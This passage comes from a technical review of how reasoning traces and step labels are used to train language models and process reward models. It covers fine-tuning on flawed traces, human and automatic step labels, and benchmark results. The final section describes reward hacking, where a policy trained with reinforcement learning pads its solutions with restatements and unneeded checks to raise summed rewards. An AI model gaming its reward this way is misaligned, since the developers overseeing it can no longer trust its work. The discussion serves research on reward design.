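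One of these flawed solutions counts the four-course programmes open to a student who must take English and at least one of two mathematics courses. The model split the possibilities into three cases but described two of them wrongly, counting the same programmes twice. It counted three programmes in each case, and the total of nine happened to be right.

Training on traces with right answers had its clearest advantage on Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines three or four given numbers to reach a target. The 2-billion-parameter model solved 36% of the puzzles after training on right-answer traces and 16% after training on wrong-answer ones, and two other models showed similar gaps. One model wrote both sets of traces, so a difference in style is unlikely to explain the result. Chandra and colleagues point out that Countdown requires an exact sequence of operations. A wrong-answer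 trace never shows a sequence that works, even if its arithmetic is correct.

On GSM8K, by contrast, fine-tuning on wrong-answer traces gave slightly higher accuracy than fine-tuning on right-answer ones (40% against 38%), with only 594 examples in each set. Fine-tuning on human-written solutions gave the lowest accuracy, 29%.

The poor results from human-written solutions are a reason to avoid asking people to write traces, not a reason to avoid having people check them. Chandra and colleagues think human solutions are too unlike what a model would write itself. When they had the Gemma model reword the human solutions without changing the mathematics, accuracy on MATH rose from 17% to 20% for the smaller model and from 30% to 37% for the 9-billion-parameter model. The larger model reached only 34% with the right-answer traces. A developer with verified human solutions can apparently keep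 their correctness and change only the wording.

### Traces from the wrong maze

*Shape of Thought* tests traces that are partly wrong. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) used traces that had nothing to do with the problem. They trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Each training example contained a maze, a trace of the standard search algorithm A\*, and a correct path. The trace listed each cell the algorithm considered and each one it finished with, so a program could check every step exactly. In a second dataset, the researchers gave each maze a trace from a different maze but kept its correct path.

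Models trained on paths alone solved 10.0% of new mazes of the same kind. Models trained with correct traces solved 79.9%, and those trained with swapped traces solved 83.3%. On a second type of maze, with loops and open spaces, models trained with correct traces solved 56.2% and those trained with swapped traces solved 89.1%.

The swapped traces can't have taught the models how to search the maze they were given. They may have helped by giving the models more tokens, and so more computation, before they produced a path. But the paths in the training data were always correct, so the experiment didn't test training on wrong answers. Mazes are also very different from mathematics in ordinary language, although Valmeekam and colleagues report largely similar results when they fine-tuned an existing 8-billion-parameter language model on the same task.

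When the researchers swapped only some of the traces, accuracy first fell, then recovered as the swapped share grew. They suggest that consistency matters more than correctness. If that also applies to language models, it is a problem for developers who filter traces by their final answers, because the traces they keep are a mix of sound and flawed ones.

### Filters and extra data

In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) tested the kinds of filters that developers use, as part of more than 1,000 experiments on how to build an open dataset of reasoning traces. For each experiment, they produced 31,600 examples, fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on them and averaged its scores on eight tests of mathematics, coding and science. They tried many ways of removing bad answers, including checks by a language model and agreement among several sampled answers, but none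 improved the results significantly.

The choice of model to write the traces mattered more. QwQ-32B was a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1, even though QwQ-32B itself scored lower on the tests. An earlier release by the same project had used answer matching and program tests to remove wrong traces, and the release after that mixed 600,000 verified examples with 200,000 unverified ones.

Work from 2026 supports the same conclusion. In *Learning from Mistakes*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that adding wrong-answer traces to the training data improved results on unfamiliar kinds of problems, compared with right-answer traces alone. They attribute this to the valid reasoning in many of these traces. As a control, *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) replaced the incorrect traces with more correct ones, keeping the total the same, and performance on general reasoning was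 similar. The incorrect traces in that experiment therefore seem to have helped because they were additional data, rather than because they were wrong.

Features that a step label doesn't record can also matter. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) compares training on traces from DeepSeek-R1-0528 and from gpt-oss-120b. Models fitted the DeepSeek traces more closely but did worse on new problems, because they had learned to start redundant approaches. Removing the most frequently branching traces raised the average score on five tests by 3.6%. The comparison also complicates the explanation in *Shape of Thought*, which uses a low initial training loss as evidence that traces suit a model.

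Even expert traces can make a model worse if their style differs too much from the model's own. *Weasel* (2026), a study of models that operate websites, reports that fine-tuning a reasoning model on another source's traces sometimes had this effect. The researchers kept the expert's actions and had the model write its own reasoning for them. This keeps the style familiar, but the model is justifying the actions after the fact, and nobody has checked its reasoning.

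### What people did for DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek, which developed the R1 reasoning model, has published one of the fuller accounts of human work on fine-tuning traces. It trained an earlier model, R1-Zero, using RL that rewarded correct answers and a required format. R1-Zero solved hard problems, but its traces were difficult to read and sometimes switched between languages.

To give R1 a better start, DeepSeek fine-tuned its base model before RL on a few thousand long traces, which it called cold-start data. DeepSeek's 2025 paper on R1 lists several sources for these traces, including R1-Zero outputs refined by human annotators. According to the later version in *Nature* and its supplement, programs kept R1-Zero traces that had correct answers and a readable format. Annotators rewrote some traces in a more natural, conversational style. A language model then used those rewrites as examples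 for rewriting more traces, and people checked the results.

DeepSeek mainly used people to make the traces readable and used programs to check whether answers were right. For a later round of fine-tuning, it collected about 600,000 reasoning traces by sampling from a partly trained model and keeping those with correct answers. It removed traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. It also tried PRMs but did not adopt them.

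Other projects have put human effort into choosing the problems instead. Guha and colleagues describe two datasets, s1 and LIMO, whose makers selected around 1,000 challenging, high-quality problems by hand. In both cases, as with R1, people worked on a small set of examples that had a large influence on the model.

### Accuracy, sound steps and new problems

None of these experiments directly measures how much checking steps adds to checking answers. In a direct test, annotators would start with one model's right-answer traces and remove those with flawed steps. Researchers would then compare fine-tuning on the remaining traces with fine-tuning on the same number of right-answer traces whose steps had not been checked, covering the same problems. The closest experiment is SPARE, by Rizvi and colleagues, where adding step labels to an answer check improved results by less than one point,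 but a language model produced those labels and the experiment used preference training.

In *Shape of Thought*, replacing a quarter of the right-answer traces with thoroughly flawed ones lowered the MATH score by five points. In ProcessBench, a similar share of right-answer traces on MATH (18.8%) contain a hidden error, but most are probably much less flawed. As a rough guess, removing them would therefore gain less than five points, and perhaps too little to notice.

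That estimate is about final answers, which nearly all of these experiments measure. The results look different when researchers check the steps. DeepMind's policy trained on human-written solutions had a much lower trace error rate than one trained only on final answers, although both got a similar share of answers right. In the maze experiment, the model trained on correct traces produced a valid trace for 97.7% of the mazes it solved. The model trained on swapped traces solved slightly more mazes but produced a valid trace for none of them.

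Even correct training data do not guarantee correct steps on harder problems. Valmeekam and colleagues trained another model on correct traces of limited length. When it solved new mazes whose searches fell in the same length range, 87.9% of its traces were valid. It solved far fewer of the mazes that needed the longest searches, and when it did solve them, only 51.8% of its traces were valid. A developer who wants sound steps on new problems therefore has to check the model's output on those problems as well as its training data.

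Checked traces do not clearly lead to better performance on unfamiliar problems either. Swapped traces did best in most of the maze tests, and wrong answers helped in *Learning from Mistakes*. But both studies measured success by final answers, so a model could have done well on new problems while writing steps a reader should not trust.

### When to pay for step checks

An answer check is usually enough for a developer who only needs right answers and has a reliable answer key. If annotators spent 30 seconds on each step of 10,000 grade-school math solutions with right answers, at about five steps per solution, they would need roughly 420 hours to remove 350 flawed solutions, or more than an hour for each one. Sampling more solutions or trying a different teacher model would cost much less.

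Solutions to harder problems have more hidden errors, but they also take longer to check. Hard2Verify averaged about two and a half hours per solution, including reviews. At that pace, checking 10,000 Olympiad-level solutions would take around 25,000 hours. If half of them were flawed, that would be about five hours of checking for each one removed. Removing them would also halve the data and leave a larger share of easy problems, because models solve those cleanly.

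Checking every step is easier to justify for a dataset of about a thousand traces than for one of a million, because each trace has more influence and the total cost is limited. It also makes sense when people will read the steps, as in a program that teaches mathematics.

For proofs and other open-ended work, a developer may have to check every step, because there is no final answer to compare. Hard2Verify, by Pandit and colleagues, found that more than half of Claude Sonnet 4's steps were correct, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were correct throughout. A developer who fine-tuned on all 72 without checking the steps would have trained on 68 flawed proofs.

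A developer who isn't sure whether every step needs checking can start with a sample. If annotators check 200 right-answer traces and find errors in 20, the rate in the full set is probably between 7% and 15%. The kinds of errors they find are as useful to know as the rate. *Shape of Thought* cites Havrilla and Iyer (2024), who found that models tolerate many isolated slips in training data but are sensitive to even a few errors that corrupt every later step. If most of the errors are arithmetic slips, the developer can probably leave them in or catch them with a calculator program. If the same false method keeps turning up, it is worth paying people to search the rest of the data for it.

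## What do human step labels give a reward model that cheaper labels do not?

Checking only the final answers is often enough when developers fine-tune on model-written traces. A reward model is harder to train this way because it has to score solutions that nobody has checked. Human step labels are most useful for training it to find the first wrong step, especially on hard problems. They help much less with choosing a solution that has the right answer, which process reward models trained on automatic labels do about as well.

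### Outcome labels

The cheapest labels come from checking final answers, but an outcome reward model (ORM) trained on them has to infer where each wrong solution went wrong. Lightman and colleagues argue that this is particularly difficult on hard problems, where most solutions contain an error and another "incorrect" label adds little information. If 95% of the solutions to a problem are wrong, learning that one more is wrong provides about 0.07 bits (−log₂ 0.95). Learning which of its eleven steps contains the first error can provide another 3.5 bits (log₂ 11).

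"Let's Verify Step by Step" (2023) compared process and outcome supervision using reward models built from GPT-4. Another version of GPT-4 wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems, and each method chose one solution per problem. The process reward model (PRM), trained on human labels for each step, chose a solution with the right answer for 78.2% of the problems. The outcome reward model (ORM), trained on whether final answers were correct, did slightly better than majority voting, which takes the most common answer. The PRM did much better than both, and its lead grew with the number of solutions.

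A good PRM can find a right answer that majority voting would miss. One problem asked for the value of tan 100° + 4 sin 100°, and 0.1% of GPT-4's solutions got it right, or about two in 1,860. The PRM still ranked a correct solution first. The researchers picked this example because it was a success, and they also show failures. In one, the PRM accepted a wrong solution to a probability problem. Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the question is how likely the bags are to match afterwards. The solution didn't account for Bob having two balls of the colour Alice gave him, so it answered 1/6 instead of 1/3.

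The ORM was more likely than the PRM to give wrong solutions high scores. On the easiest fifth of the problems, the ORM's results got slightly worse as the number of solutions increased, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the ORM scores highly. The PRM remained reliable on the same solutions.

Some MATH problems may have been in GPT-4's training data, so the researchers also tested the methods on exams published after that data was collected. AP exams are for American high-school students taking college-level courses, and the AMC is a mathematics competition. Each method chose among 100 solutions per question, and the table shows the percentage of right answers.

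| Exam | Questions | PRM | ORM | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 86.7 | 68.9 | 80.0 |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 80.0 | 68.9 | 71.7 |
| AP Physics | 45 | 86.7 | 77.8 | 82.2 |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 53.2 | 49.1 | 32.8 |
| All | 234 | 72.9 | 63.8 | 61.3 |

The PRM scored highest on every exam, including chemistry and physics, although all its step labels came from mathematics. The ORM did worse than majority voting on all three AP exams and beat it overall only because of the AMC. Each exam has so few questions that one more right answer on AP Calculus adds two percentage points, so the individual exam scores are less reliable than the total.

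### A fairer comparison

The large ORM and PRM had learned from different solutions, so the labels may not explain the whole difference between them. Lightman and colleagues therefore trained smaller reward models on identical solutions and changed only the labels. Human labels for this experiment would have cost too much, so the large PRM stood in for the annotators. It marked a step wrong if it gave the "negative" rating a probability above 20%. The small reward models learned from one of three kinds of label:

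- step labels from the large PRM, up to the first error
- one label per solution from the large PRM, "correct" only if it accepted every step
- one label per solution from a check of the final answer

Step labels gave the best results at every dataset size, from 1 to 200 solutions per problem. The large PRM's whole-solution labels also gave clearly better results than the answer check, because the PRM could reject solutions that reached the right answer through a wrong step. Step labels therefore keep flawed solutions from counting as correct and mark where the error is.

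The trend may also explain why DeepMind earlier found that a PRM and an ORM performed about equally well. In the small-scale experiment, a little process supervision did about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, and DeepMind had only 1,560 human-labelled solutions. But a PRM supplied the step labels in that experiment, and its labels are probably more consistent than a group of annotators' would be, so the experiment may overstate how much human labels would help.

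Lightman and colleagues used the same set-up to measure how much choosing which solutions to label helps. They trained a small PRM on one solution per problem and used it to score 1,000 others for each problem. Of the solutions they selected, 80% were the highest-scoring ones with wrong answers, and 20% were the highest-scoring of the rest, whether their answers were right or wrong. They estimated a 2.6-fold gain by comparing how steeply performance rose with and without this selection.

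The gain appeared to shrink in the largest dataset, perhaps because selecting 200 out of 1,000 solutions left too little variety. The estimate also leaves out the effect of retraining the selecting PRM between rounds, as OpenAI did for PRM800K. When the researchers tried retraining at small scale, training was unstable and the results did not improve.

### Monte Carlo labels

The most common substitute for a human label is a Monte Carlo label. A model tries to finish the solution several times from a given step, and the step's score is the share of these continuations that reach the known answer.

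If 12 out of 16 continuations reach the right answer, the step scores 0.75. Developers can train on this score directly, as a soft label, or convert it to a hard label, usually by marking the step correct if at least one continuation succeeds.

The score measures how likely the model is to reach the right answer from a step, not whether the step is correct. Suppose a solution to the pencil problem begins "Four rows of 6 pencils make 26". In 12 of 16 continuations, the model might recalculate, get 24, and go on to the right answer of 19, which would give the false line a score of 0.75. A correct and useful first step in a solution to an Olympiad problem would score only 0.06 if the model reached the right answer in 1 of 16 continuations.

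Sampling more continuations doesn't solve the problem for hard labels, because it reduces the number of correct steps labeled false but increases the number of false steps labeled correct. If a model repairs a certain false step in 10% of continuations, at least one of eight will succeed 57% of the time, and the step will count as correct. With 64 continuations, this will almost always happen. A correct step on a difficult problem, with a 5% chance of success per continuation, gets the wrong label 66% of the time with eight continuations but only 4% of the time with 64.

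Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, compared hard Monte Carlo labels with human labels from PRM800K. The labels matched between 61% and 67% of the time, depending on which model wrote the continuations. Larger models did not always produce better labels. A 1.5-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics reached 65.5%, while a general model with 32 billion parameters reached 63.1%. In PRM800K as a whole, 73.1% of the rated steps are labelled correct, so marking every step correct would have matched the human labels more often than the Monte Carlo labels did, unless the test sample had a different mix of correct and incorrect steps.

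Monte Carlo labels also require a lot of computation. For a 16-step solution, eight continuations per step means 128 in total. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* reduces this number with a binary search for the first error. The greatest-common-factor solution, where the model factors 200,000 wrongly at step 3, shows how it works:

1. The program starts in the middle and has the model continue from step 8. No continuation reaches 40,000, so the error is probably in the first eight steps.
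2. It tries step 4. Again, no continuation succeeds.
3. It tries step 2, and at least one succeeds.
4. It tries step 3, and none succeeds. Step 3 is therefore the first error.

This takes four checks and 32 continuations, and works only if no continuation repairs the false factorisation. The method, called OmegaPRM, also stores its continuations in a tree so later searches can start from them. It gives priority to solutions that go wrong after a point from which the model usually succeeds, much as OpenAI looked for convincing wrong answers. With the same computation, it produced 15 million labels, compared with 200,000 from checking every step. The researchers trained their PRM on 1.5 million of them.

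A PRM trained on OmegaPRM labels did better than one trained on the human labels in PRM800K. Gemini Pro wrote 64 solutions to each MATH problem, and the PRM's scores weighted a vote among their answers. This solved 69.4% of the problems with the OmegaPRM labels and 67.6% with the human ones, compared with 67.2% for an unweighted vote. GPT-4 wrote the human-labelled solutions, so the PRM trained on them may have been less familiar with Gemini's style. But familiarity can't be the whole explanation, because a PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels made step by step on Gemini's own solutions gave no improvement over the unweighted vote. The test measured only final answers, so it doesn't show which PRM was better at finding errors.

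### Turning step scores into one score

Lightman and colleagues ranked whole solutions by multiplying a PRM's step scores, which penalizes long solutions. If every step scores 0.97, a ten-step solution gets 0.74 and a thirty-step solution gets 0.40. Taking the lowest step score instead gives both 0.97, but then a solution with five doubtful steps ranks no lower than one with a single equally doubtful step. The choice made little difference for OpenAI's PRM, which solved 78.2% of the problems with the product and 77.6% with the minimum.

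How step scores are combined matters more for a PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) points out that each of its scores already estimates whether the solution will reach the correct final answer. Suppose the steps of a correct solution to a hard problem score 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0. The early scores are low only because much of the work remains. Multiplying all four gives 0.32, even though the PRM gives the finished solution a score of 1.0.

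Using only the last step's score worked better for several PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels, while the product or minimum of all the step scores worked better for those trained on human or model-judge labels. But using only the last score treats the PRM much like an ORM, since the earlier scores no longer affect the ranking.

### Model judges and formal checkers

A developer can ask a language model to read the solution and check each step, instead of guessing a step's quality from what happens later. These model-judge labels are meant to measure correctness, as human labels do. They don't require a known answer, so a developer can use them on open-ended problems.

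The main weakness of labels from LLM judges is that the judges miss errors. Zhang and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as their judge. On the very hard problems in the Omni-MATH part of ProcessBench, it accepted 90.9% of the sound solutions but found the first error in only 36.6% of the faulty ones. The training data for a PRM that uses such labels will therefore include many false steps marked as correct. If the judge and the policy come from the same model family, they may also tend to make some of the same errors, and the judge will then accept the errors the policy is most likely to make.

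Formal verification replaces the judge with a program that applies fixed rules. A proof assistant such as Lean accepts a step only if it follows from earlier statements by the rules of logic, so a convincing explanation makes no difference. FoVer, for example, trains PRMs on steps that formal tools have checked. These labels are very reliable, but the steps must be in a formal language. Someone has to translate an ordinary written solution before it can be checked, and a mistake in the translation can lead to a correct verdict on the wrong statement. The claim that 200,000 equals 2⁹ × 5⁴ is easy to translate, and a program can disprove it at once, but a remark such as "the other case is similar" is much harder to translate.

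### Human labels against their substitutes

Zhang and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model separately on human, model-judge and Monte Carlo labels, then tested the resulting process reward models on ProcessBench and best-of-8 selection.

The ProcessBench F1 score is the harmonic mean 2*ab*/(*a* + *b*), where *a* is the share of faulty solutions in which the PRM finds the exact position of the first error and *b* is the share of sound solutions it accepts. The score is low if either rate is low, so a PRM that accepts every solution scores zero. For best-of-8, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct generated eight solutions to each problem in seven test sets, and the last column shows how often the PRM selected one with the right answer.

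| Labels | Training samples | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | ProcessBench average | Best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 64.9 |
| Model judge | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| Monte Carlo | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 65.9 |

Human labels gave the best average result on ProcessBench with less than a third as much data. They all came from MATH problems, but their advantage over Monte Carlo labels was largest on the harder Olympiad-level problems. On Omni-MATH, the PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels found the first error in 12.1% of the faulty solutions and wrongly rejected 45.6% of the sound ones. One would expect this if many correct steps on hard problems had received low scores in training. On GSM8K, where a model can usually reach the right answer from a correct step,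 Monte Carlo labels gave the best result.

The model-judge and Monte Carlo labels covered the same solutions, so the difference between those two rows comes from the labels. The human labels covered other solutions, written by GPT-4 and mostly selected because they were wrong but convincing. These solutions probably contained more instructive errors than a random sample, so some of the advantage of human labels may come from OpenAI's choice of solutions. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to relabel the PRM800K solutions with a model judge and with Monte Carlo continuations, then train a PRM on each set of labels.

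### Why best-of-8 gives a different ranking

On best-of-8, the order reverses, although only one percentage point separates the three PRMs. All three scored below majority voting, which reached 66.2%. The highest possible score was 74.7%, the share of problems for which at least one of the eight solutions had the right answer.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to flawed solutions that end in right answers. Best-of-8 can reward a PRM for missing the errors in these solutions. In the face-mask problem, a strict PRM would give a low score to the solution that contains the false statement "there are 2 days in a day". If it then chose a solution with the wrong answer, it would lose the point, while a PRM that missed the false statement would get it.

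ProcessBench contains 521 solutions with a right answer but a wrong step. The PRM trained on human labels located the error in an average of 38.2% of them across the benchmark's four sources. A PRM trained on Math-Shepherd, an earlier dataset of Monte Carlo labels, averaged 3.8%, but the two PRMs differed by 0.6 points on best-of-8.

The difference between the tests is even clearer for two 72-billion-parameter reward models from the same team. The ORM and the PRM scored nearly the same on best-of-8, at 68.9 and 69.3, but 38.9 and 78.3 on ProcessBench.

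Several PRMs may have shifted from judging steps towards judging outcomes because their developers optimised them for best-of-N. In four of the PRMs that Zhang and colleagues examined, more than 40% of solutions received their lowest score on the final step, which usually contains the answer. When a developer multiplies the step scores or takes the minimum, the lowest score has the most influence, so selection often depended on the answer rather than on the earlier steps.

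### Keeping labels that two methods agree on

Monte Carlo labels and model judges tend to make different mistakes. Continuations can hide an error by repairing it, while a judge may accept an error because it sounds plausible. Zhang and colleagues therefore tried consensus filtering, keeping a solution only if both methods placed the first error at the same step or both found no error. About 40% passed. A PRM trained on these solutions did much better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels.

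Zhang and colleagues then applied the filter to a larger dataset, which left about 1.5 million samples. PRMs trained on these samples scored 73.5 on ProcessBench with 7 billion parameters and 78.3 with 72 billion, while a 7-billion-parameter PRM trained on PRM800K scored 56.5. Human labels were therefore more useful per sample, but a developer with enough computing power could get better results from filtered automatic labels. The smaller PRM also scored higher than its own judge, which scored 61.2 when tested directly.

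However, consensus filtering removes disputed cases from the training data. Zheng and colleagues also removed disputed cases when they built ProcessBench, so a PRM trained on filtered data may do better on that benchmark than on solutions where experts would disagree. The same group built both the benchmark and the PRMs, which makes tests by outsiders particularly useful.

Soft and hard labels did about equally well before filtering, but hard labels did much better afterwards, provided a step counted as wrong only if all eight continuations failed. Zhang and colleagues argue that soft labels blur the distinction between right and wrong steps, since a correct step often gets a score well below 1. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* had found soft labels better in a small test, where PRMs judged 70.1% of steps correctly with soft labels and 63.3%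 with hard ones. The best choice may depend on how noisy the labels are.

### Repairing noisy labels

Filtering discards much of the data. Xie and colleagues tried to correct the labels instead, starting with Monte Carlo labels on 128,000 solutions. First, a language model checked whether each successful continuation explicitly corrected the step in question. If it did, they counted the continuation as a failure for that step. In the pencil example, a continuation containing "That should be 24, not 26" would no longer count in favour of the false line. A continuation that uses 24 without comment might still count in its favour.

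This correction does nothing for good steps that score low because the model could not finish the problem. To fix these during training, Xie and colleagues trained a PRM on the corrected labels, had it score every step again, and replaced any label that differed too much from its score. For example, if a correct step is labeled 0, the PRM scores it 0.8, and the largest allowed difference is 0.5, the label becomes 0.8 for the next round. The approach assumes that a strong disagreement usually means the label is wrong. If the PRM is wrong instead, its mistake replaces a good label and becomes training data for the next round.

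| Training | ProcessBench average | Best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo labels | 30.4 | 71.5 |
| After correcting for repaired steps | 44.3 | 74.7 |
| After repeated relabelling as well | 57.4 | 75.9 |

The final ProcessBench score is close to the 56.5 that Zhang and colleagues got with human labels, although the training methods also differed in other ways. Best-of-8 accuracy improved too, but only to about the level of majority voting (75.8% on these test sets).

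### How few human labels are enough?

Other researchers have tried to get more from a small number of human labels. ThinkPRM and R-PRM explain their verdict on each step, and their developers use human labels only to choose which explanations to train them on. Earlier training has already given these models considerable mathematical ability, so the labels mainly teach them to apply it to checking. ThinkPRM needed only about 1% of the labels in PRM800K. But each time the model checks a solution, writing explanations takes far more computation than producing scores would.

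Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, used a random fifth of PRM800K and added a larger supply of outcome labels. An ordinary PRM scores each partial solution separately, so a label on the final answer does not directly affect the scores of earlier steps. Their PRM links the scores by estimating two probabilities for each step. The first, α, is the chance that the step introduces an error into a sound solution. The second, β, is the chance that it repairs an existing error. If *p*ₜ is the probability that the solution is sound after step *t*, then

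*p*ₜ = *p*ₜ₋₁(1 − αₜ) + (1 − *p*ₜ₋₁)βₜ.

The probability that a solution is sound, *p*, starts at *p*₀ = 1. Suppose the first line wrongly gives 26 pencils, and the PRM estimates a 0.9 probability that this line introduces an error (α). Then *p* falls to 0.10. The next line corrects the total to 24, with α at 0.05 and the probability of repairing an earlier error (β) at 0.8, so *p* rises to 0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.8, or about 0.82. Because the final *p* depends on every earlier α and β, training on the outcome also adjusts the estimates for earlier steps. Human labels train the PRM directly on whether a solution is still sound at the steps annotators rated.

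Gan and colleagues trained versions of the PRM with each kind of label alone and with both, then tested them on ProcessBench, best-of-N, and beam search. Their beam search kept four partial solutions at a time, extended each in eight ways, and used the PRM to choose the best four of the resulting 32.

| Labels | ProcessBench | Best-of-N | Beam search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human step labels only | 58.3 | 72.0 | 59.7 |
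| Outcome labels only | 56.2 | 74.2 | 69.5 |
| Both | 65.8 | 74.4 | 72.2 |

Adding human step labels to outcome labels raised the ProcessBench score by 9.6 points but barely affected best-of-N results. Training on outcome labels alone gave a ProcessBench score surprisingly close to that from human labels, similar to DeepMind's finding that an outcome reward model (ORM) can learn much of what step labels record. However, training used three outcome-labelled solutions for every step-labelled one, and the outcome labels came from a dataset that a language model had already screened to remove doubtful cases.

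Old human labels may also work poorly for new models. An ordinary PRM trained on human step labels chose a right answer 46.0% of the time from a DeepSeek reasoning model's solutions, which were right 51.6% of the time on average. The PRM trained on both kinds of label reached 63.3% with the same model's solutions. PRM800K contains short GPT-4 solutions, and most of its labels stop at the first error, so it has few examples of a model correcting itself.

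### Training without any labels

Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) used neither step labels nor known answers in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*. Their method starts with the probabilities that a language model already assigns to text. They place a plus or minus sign after each step and measure the probability the model assigns to the signs.

Suppose the model gives a plus sign a probability of 0.9 after the first step of a three-step solution, 0.3 after the second and 0.6 after the third. Each possible position of the first error then has a score:

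- error at step 1: 0.1
- error at step 2: 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63
- error at step 3: 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.4 ≈ 0.11
- no error: 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.6 ≈ 0.16

The most plausible first error is at step 2. Choosing the most plausible label for one solution at a time is a form of model judging. Gadetsky and colleagues instead put several solutions and their proposed labels into the same prompt, so the earlier ones serve as examples for the later ones. They then trained a PRM to propose the labels that the model rated most plausible as a group. This can fail if every solution gets the same label, because the repetition makes each label look probable whether or not it is true. They had to add a correction to prevent this.

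The resulting PRM averaged about 48 on ProcessBench, compared with 37 for the same language model judging one solution at a time, and gained the most on the two hardest sets of problems. Gadetsky and colleagues acknowledge that it may still trail the best supervised PRMs at locating errors. On best-of-8, the PRM reached 60.1%, compared with 60.0% for one trained in the same way on human labels.

The tie on best-of-8 does not show that human labels are unnecessary. All the PRMs in that comparison scored between 60.0% and 60.8%, including some that are very weak at locating errors. The method also benefits indirectly from human work. Its PRM was trained on solutions from PRM800K, and OpenAI had selected most of those using an answer check and a PRM trained on human labels. A developer starting in a new subject would first have to find solutions with similarly instructive mistakes.

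### Where automatic labels run out

Most of these results come from problems with a known answer. Hard2Verify is a harder test, with recent Olympiad problems and strict expert labels. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, the larger of the PRMs trained with consensus filtering, scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but 37.3 on Hard2Verify.

The difference has several possible causes. Most Hard2Verify problems ask for proofs or other open-ended answers, whereas this PRM was trained on problems with answers that a program could check. The solutions in Hard2Verify also came from stronger models, whose mistakes are probably harder to spot. Its labels are stricter too, so a PRM could lose points by applying a more lenient standard.

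General-purpose models vary just as much. When Zhang and colleagues asked OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, to check solutions on ProcessBench, it scored 87.9, higher than any PRM they tested. On individual steps in Hard2Verify, the harmonic mean of accuracy on correct and incorrect steps is about 86 for GPT-5 and about 25 for the older GPT-4.1. Newer models may do better still, but a strong score on ProcessBench is no longer good evidence that a model can check a difficult proof.

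Proofs are also where developers have the fewest substitutes for human labels. Without a final answer to compare, a program can't produce outcome labels or Monte Carlo labels, and consensus filtering loses one of its two methods. Formal checkers can help if someone translates the proof into a formal language. Otherwise, developers have to rely on a model judge or pay experts. GPT-5 missed about one in five incorrect steps on Hard2Verify, and a PRM trained on its labels would learn to accept those steps. Experts are much slower, so it makes sense to have them mainly check steps that the judge accepts and that later parts of the proof depend on.

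## What happens when a model is trained against a process reward model?

In best-of-N selection, a wrong PRM score can lead to a bad choice of solution for one problem, but it doesn't change the model that writes the solutions. In reinforcement learning (RL), the scores are used to update that model, called the policy, which then writes the next batch of solutions for the same PRM to score. If the PRM scores some kind of text too highly, the policy learns to write more of it, so the PRM ends up scoring solutions that are less and less like the ones annotators labelled.

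### How step scores enter training

A PRM gives a reward at the end of each step, unlike an answer check, so training can treat sound and careless steps in the same solution differently.

A step also affects what follows it. A bad plan in step 2 may be the reason that step 6 fails. RL therefore credits each step with its return, which is normally the sum of its own reward and all later ones:

*G*ₜ = *r*ₜ + γ*r*ₜ₊₁ + γ²*r*ₜ₊₂ + …

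Here *r*ₜ is the reward for step *t*, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight of later rewards. If γ is 1 and the three steps of a solution earn 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, their returns are 2.4, 1.5 and 0.7. Training then subtracts a baseline from each return, representing what the policy would normally get. The difference is called the advantage. The tokens in a step become more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative.

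An older algorithm, PPO, estimates the baseline by training a second model about the same size as the policy. DeepSeek introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO) in its 2024 DeepSeekMath paper to avoid training this second model, as *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) explains. GRPO instead uses the average reward over several attempts at the same problem as the baseline.

A developer with an answer key can combine step rewards with a reward for the final answer. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) calculates one advantage from the answer check and another from the PRM's scores, then adds them. DeepMind's PRM-RL used the PRM to choose steps and then fine-tuned on the chosen ones, so it needed no returns.

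### Why adding up the rewards goes wrong

Suppose a PRM gives 0.9 to every acceptable step. A solution with 5 such steps earns 4.5 in total, and one with 15 earns 13.5. If these are the only two attempts at a problem, their average reward is 9 and the standard deviation is 4.5, so the long solution gets an advantage of +1 and the short one gets −1. The right and wrong answers in the pencil example also got +1 and −1, but these two solutions differ only in length. The policy can therefore raise its reward by restating the question, announcing its next step and adding unnecessary checks.

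An answer check may not prevent this. If the short solution is right and earns an extra point, its total is 5.5, still far below 13.5.

Cheng and colleagues show the problem in a solution from their training runs. In the first three steps, the model discusses how to rotate a complex number, and in the other six it carries out the calculation, with several mistakes. Their PRM gives negative scores to steps it classifies as wrong. The table shows its scores and the resulting returns, before any baseline is subtracted. The last column uses a softened version of the minimum rule, explained below.

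| Step | PRM score | Return from the sum | Return from the softened minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (discussion) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2 (discussion) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 |
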